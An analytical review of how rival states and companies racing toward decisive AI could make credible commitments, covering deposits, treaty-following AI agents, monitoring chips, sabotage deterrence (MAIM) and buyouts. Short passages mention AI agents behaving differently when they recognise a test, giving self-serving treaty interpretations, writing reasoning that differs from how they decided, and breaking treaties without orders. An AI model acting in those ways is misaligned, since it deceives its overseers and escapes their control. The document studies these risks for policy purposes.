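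Costs that A will have to pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail for the same reason. They don't change what A gains by dominating B instead of holding back. A cost that depends on A's behaviour does change this, as an aggressive A's payoffs show when the commitment costs 7:

| Type of cost | Payoff from dominating B | Payoff from holding back | What an aggressive A does |
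|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | Dominates B |
| Paid at the start, whatever A does | −1 | −7 | Dominates B |
| Paid later, whatever A does | −1 | −7 | Dominates B |
| Reputation, lost only if A dominates B | −1 | 0 | Holds back |
| Deposit, returned if A holds back | −1 | 0 | Holds back |

Reputation and deposits work only if A would lose at least 6, the full value of dominance, by breaking its commitment. B then no longer needs to know whether A is aggressive, though it still won't know, since both types will make the commitment.

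A commitment can reveal A's type in one case. An aggressive A might fear that B will catch up if A doesn't use its advantage, and might consider that outcome at least as bad as a war now. Such an A would refuse a penalty of 8 or more, because dominating B and incurring the penalty would leave it no better off than a war. B would then attack, taking the refusal as proof that A is aggressive.

These results assume that A's aims stay the same. Suppose A accepts a penalty of 7 but a later government values dominance at 12. That government would accept the penalty and still gain 5. B waits only if it puts the chance of such a change at 20% or less. If the chance is 5% a year, the cumulative chance is 19% after four years and 23% after five, so B would wait four years but not five.

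### Reputation and domestic law

An American president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), who concluded that the risk of such damage can make assurances credible. But American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish a dominant country.

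The side that gets ahead would lose something by subjugating its rivals, because it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have prospered by outgrowing them. Patell and Guest doubt that this loss alone would restrain an aggressive government.

Congress could make a first strike politically harder by requiring the president to consult it beforehand. But presidents have ordered limited attacks without its approval, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. A new law might also miss an attack by AI systems if it were worded like a bill introduced in 2014, which covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI attack might involve no soldiers and end within a day. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm other countries by suggesting that the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

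### Deposits and automatic penalties

A could back its promise by placing something valuable in escrow with an independent third party, which would return it only if A kept its word. This deposit doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments caring about a broken promise. But if A gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day.

Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips to avoid this problem. A could keep many chips in a country it doesn't control. Because A could use them remotely, it could leave them there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if A broke its promise. A would have to trust the host not to copy the models running on the chips, and would need to replace the chips as better ones appeared. Alternatively, the third party could return a deposit some years after A reached an agreed level of AI capability, which would give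 B time to catch up or negotiate.

A deposit has to exceed the value of dominance, which nobody can measure, and voters might reject one that large. To keep the deposit valuable, A could add to it as A's economy grew, or deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

If A became dominant, it might also take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack on B, so A would have to strike the host and B at the same time.

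A machine, rather than a third party, could impose the penalty. For example, a device could cut the power to A's military data centres if it detected that A had launched a first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But forged evidence could trigger the device and disarm an innocent country. A might also build new AI systems that the device didn't control.

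### Removing the option to dominate

A could instead make itself unable to dominate B, for instance by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or reliably refuse to help. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". If it works, neither the value of dominance nor a change of government matters any longer. B doesn't need complete proof. In the example, B would hold off if it were 80% confident that A couldn't dominate it, even if it were certain that A wanted to.

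B would find it difficult to reach that level of confidence, because it would have to check the AI systems it knew about and also satisfy itself that A had no secret ones. That might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits.

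A could require every system to build only successors with the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this would make it harder to correct a system with the wrong goals, and that someone could use the same method to make harmful principles permanent.

Limits on weapons might be easier to check than limits on AI. In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints on offensive use. One version could fire only after an attack on its owner. But the owner could fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked. A missile that disabled itself on entering B's airspace would need to detect only its own location. Even so, B would have to be sure that A had no significant stock of ordinary weapons. Nuclear powers already use locks to prevent unauthorised launches, but these restrain individual officers, not the government.

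### Written limits and treaties that AI systems follow

A government could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, a document that describes how a developer intends an AI system to behave. Training makes a system more likely to follow its specification, but users often find ways around such limits, and anyone who has the weights can easily remove them. A written limit is therefore mainly a signal. Patell and Guest think the signal would be stronger if the government had to follow a public process to change the limit.

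*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal. States would deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and would obey their government unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would identify any provisions its plan might violate and consider the plausible interpretations. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of a body set up under the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the plan was to breach the treaty, and refuse to carry it out if the risk was above an agreed level.

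They argue that obedient agents without such limits would make a government's promises even harder to believe. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders or leak them to the press, and they may fear prosecution. An agent built only to obey would have no such reasons to refuse. It might even break a treaty without an order if it judged that this would help its government, and other countries could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach.

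AI systems already have some of the necessary legal skill. In 2025, researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the Jessup competition, a prestigious international law contest. The scores ranged from average to superior, and some were close to perfect, but judges found the substantive analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity.

Making an agent impartial may be harder than making it good at law. Training can make a system favour the answers its users want, so an agent might interpret the treaty to suit its own government. The reasoning it writes down may also differ from the process that produced its decision. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that governments could test each other's agents until they accepted the results, without fully understanding how the agents reached them. But some AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test, and a government could replace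 an agent after it had passed.

If the treaty covered only some of a government's agents, the government could give forbidden work to agents in a department it didn't cover. And if A could withdraw at will, it could do so as soon as it gained its advantage.

### Chips that enforce an agreement

Another proposal is to build the limits into the hardware. In *Part III* of a series on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips with a second processor that monitors what the chip does, inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove that a training run had stayed within an agreed size while revealing little else, so inspection would expose fewer secrets. It could also block forbidden work. Patell and Guest report that the technology might take several years to develop.

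Each side would worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two monitoring processors, one made by each side, and locking the device whenever their outputs differ. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered chips that a country had slipped into production.

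An agreement could use the chips only for verification, so that each side could break the rules but not without being noticed. Or the chips could enforce the rules themselves and accept changes only with the digital signatures of all the major parties. A then could not escape the rules as soon as it got ahead, even if a new government with different aims took power. A could gradually produce ordinary chips, but B would have time to respond.

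Aarne and Petrie model whether two rivals would keep such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side, and cheating starts a race. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. R is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and Q is the cheater's chance of winning if it doesn't. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

W × (1 − R) × Q < 1

They assume that W is at most 1.5 and R is at least 0.1. Cheating then pays only if it gives a side more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, only slightly better than even odds:

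| Value of winning | Limit on Q if the risk of catastrophe is 5% | Limit on Q if it is 10% | Limit on Q if it is 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

Fast detection lets the rival start racing almost immediately, which brings the cheater's chance of winning down towards 50%, but not much lower if the two sides are otherwise equal. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, an agreement therefore fails once winning is worth more than about 2.2, however good the verification is.

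The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. Aarne and Petrie say a state that valued resources in proportion to their quantity might put the value of winning between 2 and 10. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that view and the view that states mostly want to keep what they have. Their figure for the risk of catastrophe draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume the risk would be higher without international coordination.

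The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit of 74% would fall to 68%.

A leader might refuse to join the agreement in the first place. If A has an 80% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement. B could make up the difference with a concession worth more than 0.08.

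Aarne and Petrie think that verification alone would probably be more stable than rules built into the chips. If one side found a way around the built-in rules, it could build up a lead while its rival's chips remained locked, and refuse to sign any change that would release them. If the chips only verified compliance, both sides could abandon the agreement immediately. That would be dangerous if a few hours of unrestricted computing were enough to gain a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie don't consider this very plausible at present.

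### Whether partial reassurance is enough

None of these measures would fully reassure B if it were certain that A was about to gain a decisive advantage and that A wanted to use it. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less certain. B might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that A will get it, or that A would use it to dominate B.

Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that A will get it if it is, and a 70% chance that A would then dominate B. The overall chance of domination is 28%, above the 20% that B will tolerate in the earlier example, so B attacks. If A's commitments lowered the 70% to 45%, the overall chance would fall to 18% and B would wait. The commitments might not have to last forever, since B may expect to catch up eventually.

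Others doubt that a state would stake its survival on a rival's promises. Patell and Guest quote Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them", and reply that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately.

Their model shows when the objection is strongest. B tolerates a risk of being dominated equal to the cost of attacking divided by the cost of being dominated. If domination would cost B 100 instead of 10 and a war would still cost 2, B would tolerate a risk of only 2%, and partial reassurance would rarely be enough. If the war might also turn nuclear and cost B 50, B would tolerate a 50% risk. Reassurance is therefore more likely to prevent a full-scale war than to prevent covert sabotage, which might cost B very little.

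B may also want more than a promise that A won't threaten it. Aarne and Petrie distinguish guarantees of sovereignty, under which A can get far ahead but must not threaten B, from guarantees that preserve the balance of power. A would much prefer to guarantee B's sovereignty, because A could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. But B might later face new weapons that nobody had thought to ban, and by then it might be too weak to renegotiate. So B may use the strength it still has to demand limits on A's lead, shared access to the best models, or a veto over new training runs.

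### Promises that depend on what the other side does

A can also promise to hold back only if B does. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, show why this condition matters in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. If A commits to holding back whatever B does, B races and gets 4. If A commits to holding back only if B does, B gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it holds back too.

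Such commitments are usually hard to make because they have to cover more possibilities than a simple promise. Legal contracts do this with the consent of everyone involved. Separate promises can sometimes have the same effect. Under one plan for electing the American president, participating states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise.

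AI might make conditional promises easier, because one program can read another before deciding what to do. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program could be written to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. If A uses this program, B's best choice is to use it too, and both cooperate even if they meet only once. But even a trivial difference between the two programs would stop them from cooperating. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews later versions in which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will do the same. It also cites experiments in which language-model agents showed both cooperation and deception in games of this kind.

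Reading a program helps only if that program will make the decision. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that these methods can fail when one side can't inspect all of the other's code, or when the other side can change its code after the inspection. A state would have an obvious reason to make such a change once it had gained the lead.

Promises between AI agents may be even less reliable than promises between people. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) observes that people can create and delete agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. It develops ways for agents to negotiate contracts with each other and tests how these affect their behaviour. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting agents to tools that people already use, including escrow payments and legal contracts. But rival states usually have no court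 to enforce such contracts.

Making commitments more binding also creates risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that others may believe an AI system's commitment only if no human can override it. Rivals would then have a reason to hand decisions to AI and give up the ability to correct its mistakes. They might also enter a "commitment race", in which each tries to lock in its demands before the other does. If A locks in a demand for half the prize and B for 70%, they will fight even though both would have preferred a compromise.

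Conditional programs don't necessarily prevent this. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes one that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. A reader's comment on the essay proposes that incompatible demands should hurt both sides without being disastrous. Each side would destroy part of what the other received, in proportion to how far their demands overlapped. Each would end up with 47% of the prize if both demanded 51%, but only 20% if both demanded 60%.

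Other researchers look for "safe Pareto improvements", restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed not to leave any party worse off.

A state that can bind itself may also attract more demands. Patell and Guest worry that if the United States had a reliable way to make commitments about its AI, adversaries could threaten it into making unreasonable ones. They therefore favour mechanisms that can guarantee other countries' sovereignty but can enforce little else.

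## How likely states are to attack a rival's AI project

A state that doesn't trust its rival's promises can try to stop the rival's AI project by force. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that no superpower would let another turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage against any such attempt, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the response. They think MAIM could keep the peace, because a state that expects its rivals to sabotage its project has less reason to race.

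In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to attack, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions, but its comparison refers to preventive attacks instead of preventive wars. Attacks need not grow into wars, so war could be unlikely even if sabotage were fairly common.

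### What would tempt a state to attack

The later report, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, lists four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

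The bargaining model suggests one reason why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more likely to attack than a state without AGI. A patient state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If state A could use its AGI to win a war that destroyed only a tenth of the prize, it would attack to avoid a fall of more than 0.11. A state without AGI would have to fight with its existing weapons. If that war destroyed three-tenths of the prize, the state would attack only to avoid a fall of more than 0.43. It would also be relying on a forecast of what AGI could do, whereas A would already know.

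Bas and Coe studied the same two situations for new weapons in general in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012). They find that when one side already has the weapon, war is more likely if the other side will probably get it too and this would cause a large and lasting shift in power. When neither side has it, war is more likely if one is much closer to getting it and both expect a war once that side succeeds.

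Whether a state attacks also depends on what its leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war but also less careful about losing control of AI. Leaders who did take it seriously might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in a series of RAND exercises wanted a more aggressive response if they thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it. That response would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Clark points out that explaining the power of advanced AI to governments could itself make an attack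 more likely.

China might not want to attack even if its leaders expected the United States to build AGI first. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans lead, copy what they built and try to put it to better use. An attack would then destroy research that China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

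### One attempt at a number

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough probabilities on the argument for MAIM. He works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the potential attacker:

| Claim | His probability, if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
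| China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25% for the whole sequence. The first two give a 42% chance of attacks that cause a serious delay. If the United States backs down in 60% of those cases, that leaves a 17% chance that it suffers such attacks and refuses to back down, which is the most dangerous outcome.

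These numbers are compatible with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion, although they look much more alarming. Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, most of which might never lead to war. His figures are also personal judgements, and he notes that the claims affect each other. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard.

Delaney expects China to distrust American promises of restraint. But he points out that a dominant United States might leave China alone even if it could defeat it, because a confrontation could still put American cities at risk or divert resources from rapid growth. He also thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has less hope of competing in AI.

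### What the threat of sabotage has to achieve

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. One state sets a clear limit and credibly threatens to respond if its rival crosses it. For AI, this means that both states must understand the limit, and the state making the threat must be able to see its rival's progress and act in time without starting a much larger war.

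In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI meets these conditions as well as nuclear weapons do. A missile launch is easy to detect and attribute, but an AI project might become dangerous without its rivals noticing, or in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states already spy on each other's technology and that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground. The specific limit they propose is fully automated AI research by many AI systems. They accept that poor visibility could cause a mistaken attack, but say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence. That is true, but a policy of attacking on suspicion would make such mistakes more harmful. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for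 AI advantage*, fear that constant suspicion would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a limit doesn't have to be exact to work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But Wildeford and Delaney argue that the same policy could deter China from launching a cyberattack on an American AI project, because China might fear a nuclear response. The example shows that a vague threat can work, but this threat does more to protect the American project from attack than to limit what it develops.

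In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that China might risk nuclear retaliation to attack the American project if it saw the project as a threat to its existence. They note that both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange, so China could not be sure that a limited attack would bring nuclear retaliation.

The two sides also disagree about how long a rival would have to respond. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years according to most projections. They add that if a limit at automated research proved too late, states could agree on an earlier one, provided they could check compliance well enough.

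### Limited sabotage and the incentive to race

Limited sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is also a weaker threat. Suppose A would gain 5 by finishing a forbidden project, and B has some chance of noticing in time to stop it. If B would respond with a war, a loss of 10 for A, then A would hold back once that chance was above 33%. If B would only wreck the project, a loss of 1 for A, the chance would have to be above 83%.

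Rehman and his co-authors make the related objection that a state loses roughly as much by halting its AI programme as it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to escape. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage should apply only to the most dangerous kinds of development, so that a state which stays within the limits keeps something worth protecting. In the example, suppose slower development would be worth 2 to A, and A would lose this if B attacked. A would then hold back if B's chance of noticing were above 50%, rather than above 83%.

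Hendrycks and Khoja also see some value in sabotage that fails to deter. A state determined to race would have to spend resources defending its project, and its refusal to negotiate would show its rivals that it was dangerous. Starting with small attacks could show how seriously a rival took the matter and leave time to talk before larger ones. They say that B doesn't need A to know who sabotaged its project, because the purpose is to stop the project, not to punish A. But A can't learn where B's limit is from a failure that looks like an accident.

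### Whether to protect the data centres

Burdette and Demelash's later report recommends making AI development less dependent on a few vulnerable sites, so that an attack would achieve less. In an earlier example, B saw a 28% chance that A would dominate it. B would lose 10 if dominated and 2 by attacking. If an attack were certain to remove the danger, B would attack, because it would avoid an average loss of 2.8 by accepting a loss of 2. If A's defences cut the attack's chance of success below 71%, B would do better to wait.

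Mueller warns that defences are much less useful when the attacker would lose little by attacking. If B would lose only 0.1 by trying covert sabotage, B would try it even with a 4% chance of success. A would also have to threaten retaliation or offer B a reason to leave the project alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid some of these defences because they fear that a heavily protected, secretive project would look like a bid for dominance and cause panic. They want each side to keep the ability to stop the other, whereas RAND wants to make an attack pointless. Even on RAND's view, the period while the defences are going up is difficult, because a rival that can still succeed may attack now if it expects that an attack next year would fail.

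### What happened with nuclear weapons

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. This is the closest historical case to the one Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, in which a country attacks to preserve a monopoly. The American advantage was limited. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs at the end of 1947, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last longer. Three weeks after the Soviet test, before the US government had confirmed it, an official estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

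Rivals have sometimes attacked nuclear programmes since then, and have sometimes considered an attack and decided against it:

| Programme | What its rivals did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and sounded out the Soviet Union | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme |
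| North Korea, 1994 | The United States planned a strike but agreed a freeze instead | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor under construction | Syria did not retaliate openly |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar |

These cases show that governments will use force to stop a rival's technology, even when they aren't already at war. They also show that an attack can make a programme larger and harder to see. But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, so the cases where nobody attacked may be a better guide to how they would behave.

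We can't use the list to estimate how often such rivalries lead to attacks, because it leaves out many programmes that nobody came close to bombing. It also doesn't show how many governments gave up a programme, or never began one, because they feared an attack. Those cases would be successes for deterrence, but they leave little evidence.

### How uncertainty affects the decision to strike

Debs and Monteiro argue that preventive war requires secrecy, which might explain why some of those successes exist. When A can hope to arm in secret, B may have to act on suspicion and may attack even though A has no programme. *Known Unknowns* (2014) uses this argument to help explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

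Their argument supports Hendrycks and Khoja's case for making AI projects more visible, but it assumes that B is willing to carry out its threat once it sees the project. If carrying out the threat would start a nuclear war, the threat might not be believable even if B could see everything.

In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), a programme's estimated time to completion also predicts war. A state can wait while success is still distant, because the programme might fail by itself or the two sides might reach a deal.

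The more B would lose by attacking, the more likely A's success must be before B should attack. Suppose that B would lose 10 if A succeeded and 2 if B attacked, and that each month there is an 8% chance that A's project fails or the two sides settle. By waiting a month, B has an 8% chance of avoiding the loss of 2, but it loses an extra 8 if A succeeds first. B should therefore wait until A has more than a 2% chance of succeeding in the next month. If B would lose 8 by attacking, because an attack might lead to nuclear war, it should wait until that chance is above 32%.

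Nuclear rivals would thus have reason to delay an attack until very late. They would also need much better intelligence, since a small error about the completion date could lead them to attack a harmless project or miss the last chance to attack a dangerous one. The American estimate in 1949 of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was wrong by almost four years. Errors that large would make the timing of a late attack on an AI project close to guesswork.

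Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection as Mueller that this long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. She thinks faster and more open development could be safer, because states would spend less time guessing about each other's abilities. Faster development would help only if it were also more open, because a fast project that rivals could not see would leave them just as uncertain and give them less time to decide.

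### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Frontier AI projects, like nuclear programmes, need expensive facilities that satellites can see, and outsiders find it hardest to judge how close the work is to success. Bombing a reactor can remove the only source of material for a bomb, but an AI developer might have copies of its model elsewhere and could move its work to other data centres. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could still cause long delays, because the best AI hardware depends on fragile supply chains.

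There is also no equivalent of a nuclear test to show everyone clearly that a country has built superintelligence. And AI data centres serve ordinary businesses, whereas governments built nuclear weapons for war. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments come to understand the danger, and compare it to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Mueller adds that a war over something else, such as Taiwan, could make AI facilities a target anyway.

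An attack on an AI project may also come from the weaker side. In the nuclear cases in the table, the attackers or would-be attackers were stronger than the country they wanted to stop. A country that attacked the leading AI project would probably be behind in AI and might be weaker in other ways, so it would have more to fear from retaliation than Israel did in 1981.

Critics often object that MAIM lacks the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. Mazarr says it reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate and neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, states would instead have to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and say the better comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. Because those efforts included bombing, the comparison makes their proposal easier to understand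 but less reassuring.

### Making an attack unnecessary

In 2026, RAND researchers proposed two strategies that do not rely on threats to sabotage a rival's AI. Under Mazarr's, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres, infrastructure and society against attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr gives most weight to this protection.

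Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. His case depends more on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others, so neither country will face a single moment when it must attack or accept defeat. He reports that Chinese experts also seem to see the competition as gradual, with the spread and use of AI mattering as much as having the best model.

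If the AI race moves faster than he expects, his strategy would be much less effective. A promise not to attack would do little to reassure a state that expected to become defenceless within months. But some of his measures would still be useful, because protected data centres and a secure means of retaliation make a sudden attack less attractive to either side.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies less on a particular forecast. It proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI however it unfolds, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Frelinger and Mueller drew the idea from developments that made the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers more stable. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow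 it down, so it could reduce the temptation to attack even if China didn't cooperate, but it would leave both countries free to build a dangerous system.

States could also use force only to uphold agreed rules. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Brundage suggests that a coalition of states could back safety and security standards with trade penalties and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. He distinguishes this from a preventive attack because the target would have broken a rule that everyone knew beforehand. The coalition would also offer benefits for complying, such as early access to new AI products. The plan would be hardest to apply to the United States or China, since both could resist the penalties and would be reluctant to let a coalition decide when they had broken the rules.

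Talks between the two governments have so far made the most visible progress on a narrower danger, the use of AI in nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the subject has come up at several of their summits. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding limits what each country lets AI do with its own weapons, but it does not limit the systems either can build or rule out attacks on data centres. Mazarr suggests that the two could next work together against a threat they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. This would not require either side to give up its lead.

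## Whether rival firms can settle more easily than states

If A and B are companies, one can buy the other out. In the running example, A expects 0.48 from racing to build a decisive AI system and B expects 0.32. If A pays B 0.4 to leave the race, A keeps 0.6 and both are better off. The companies divide money instead of the system.

A state that accepts such a payment can still fight afterwards, but a company that has sold its chips, models and patents has little left to race with. A court can also often hold the company to a promise not to compete for some years after the sale. The buyer can therefore safely pay the whole price at once.

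A fixed price is a gamble when nobody knows what the system will be worth. A merger avoids this by paying in shares. A's owners might take 60% of the combined company and B's owners 40%. If the system turned out to be ten times as valuable as expected, B's owners would have a stake worth 4 instead of 0.4, without depending on A's generosity. Both sides do better under any split within the bargaining range than by racing. The majority could still try to cheat, for instance by selling the system's services cheaply to another company it owned, but the minority could sue.

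A licence is a smaller step, in which firm A keeps the model and firm B buys the right to use it for some years. This shares the income but leaves A in the lead and in control.

These deals bind only the companies that sign them. Other developers can carry on, and employees can leave to start a new company, as some OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

### Dividing one asset when valuations are secret

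A sale is harder to arrange if neither company knows what the system is worth to the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a sole owner and a buyer in this position will sometimes miss a sale that would benefit both. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer found in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) that partners who own an asset together can avoid this problem if their shares are close enough to equal.

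In their model, each partner knows only its own valuation, and the valuations are independent draws from the same distribution. The partners want a procedure that always gives the asset to whoever values it most, uses only their own money, and lets each partner expect to do at least as well as by keeping its share.

A sole owner can only sell, so it gains by exaggerating what the asset is worth to it. A partner with half the asset doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling. If it exaggerates, it may have to pay too much for the other half, and if it understates the value, it may sell its own half for too little. These risks make it easier to get partners to report their valuations honestly. An owner of 90% has a lot to sell and little to buy, so it is in nearly the same position as a sole owner.

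For two partners whose valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, their condition reduces to a simple formula. After giving both partners enough reason to take part and be honest, the procedure has an average of 1/3 − (rA² + rB²)/2 left over, where rA and rB are the partners' shares. If this number is negative, an outsider would have to make up the difference:

| A's share | B's share | Average amount left over | Can the asset always go to the partner that values it most? |
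|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.083 | Yes |
| 60% | 40% | 0.073 | Yes |
| 79% | 21% | 0 | Only just |
| 90% | 10% | −0.077 | No |
| 100% | 0% | −0.167 | No |

The 79% limit depends on how the valuations are distributed. For any distribution in the model, though, equal shares allow an efficient settlement and sole ownership does not.

Cramton and his co-authors also designed an auction that achieves this result. With two equal partners, the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other the difference between their bids. Each partner's best bid is half the square of its valuation. If A values the system at 0.8 and B at 0.6, A bids 0.32, B bids 0.18, and A pays B 0.14. If A owned 60%, B would pay A 0.05 before the bidding to compensate for A's larger share.

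B has reason to regret the result, because its half share was worth 0.3 to it and it now has 0.14. Before the auction it expected about 0.35, because it might have won or faced a higher bid. B is much like the loser of a costless lottery, but a company that signed a contract before bidding cannot simply take the system back.

Many partnerships use a simpler rule, where one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. This can leave the asset with the partner who values it less. With equal shares and the same spread of valuations, if A valued the system at 0.8, its best price would be 0.65. If B valued the system at 0.7, B would then buy it.

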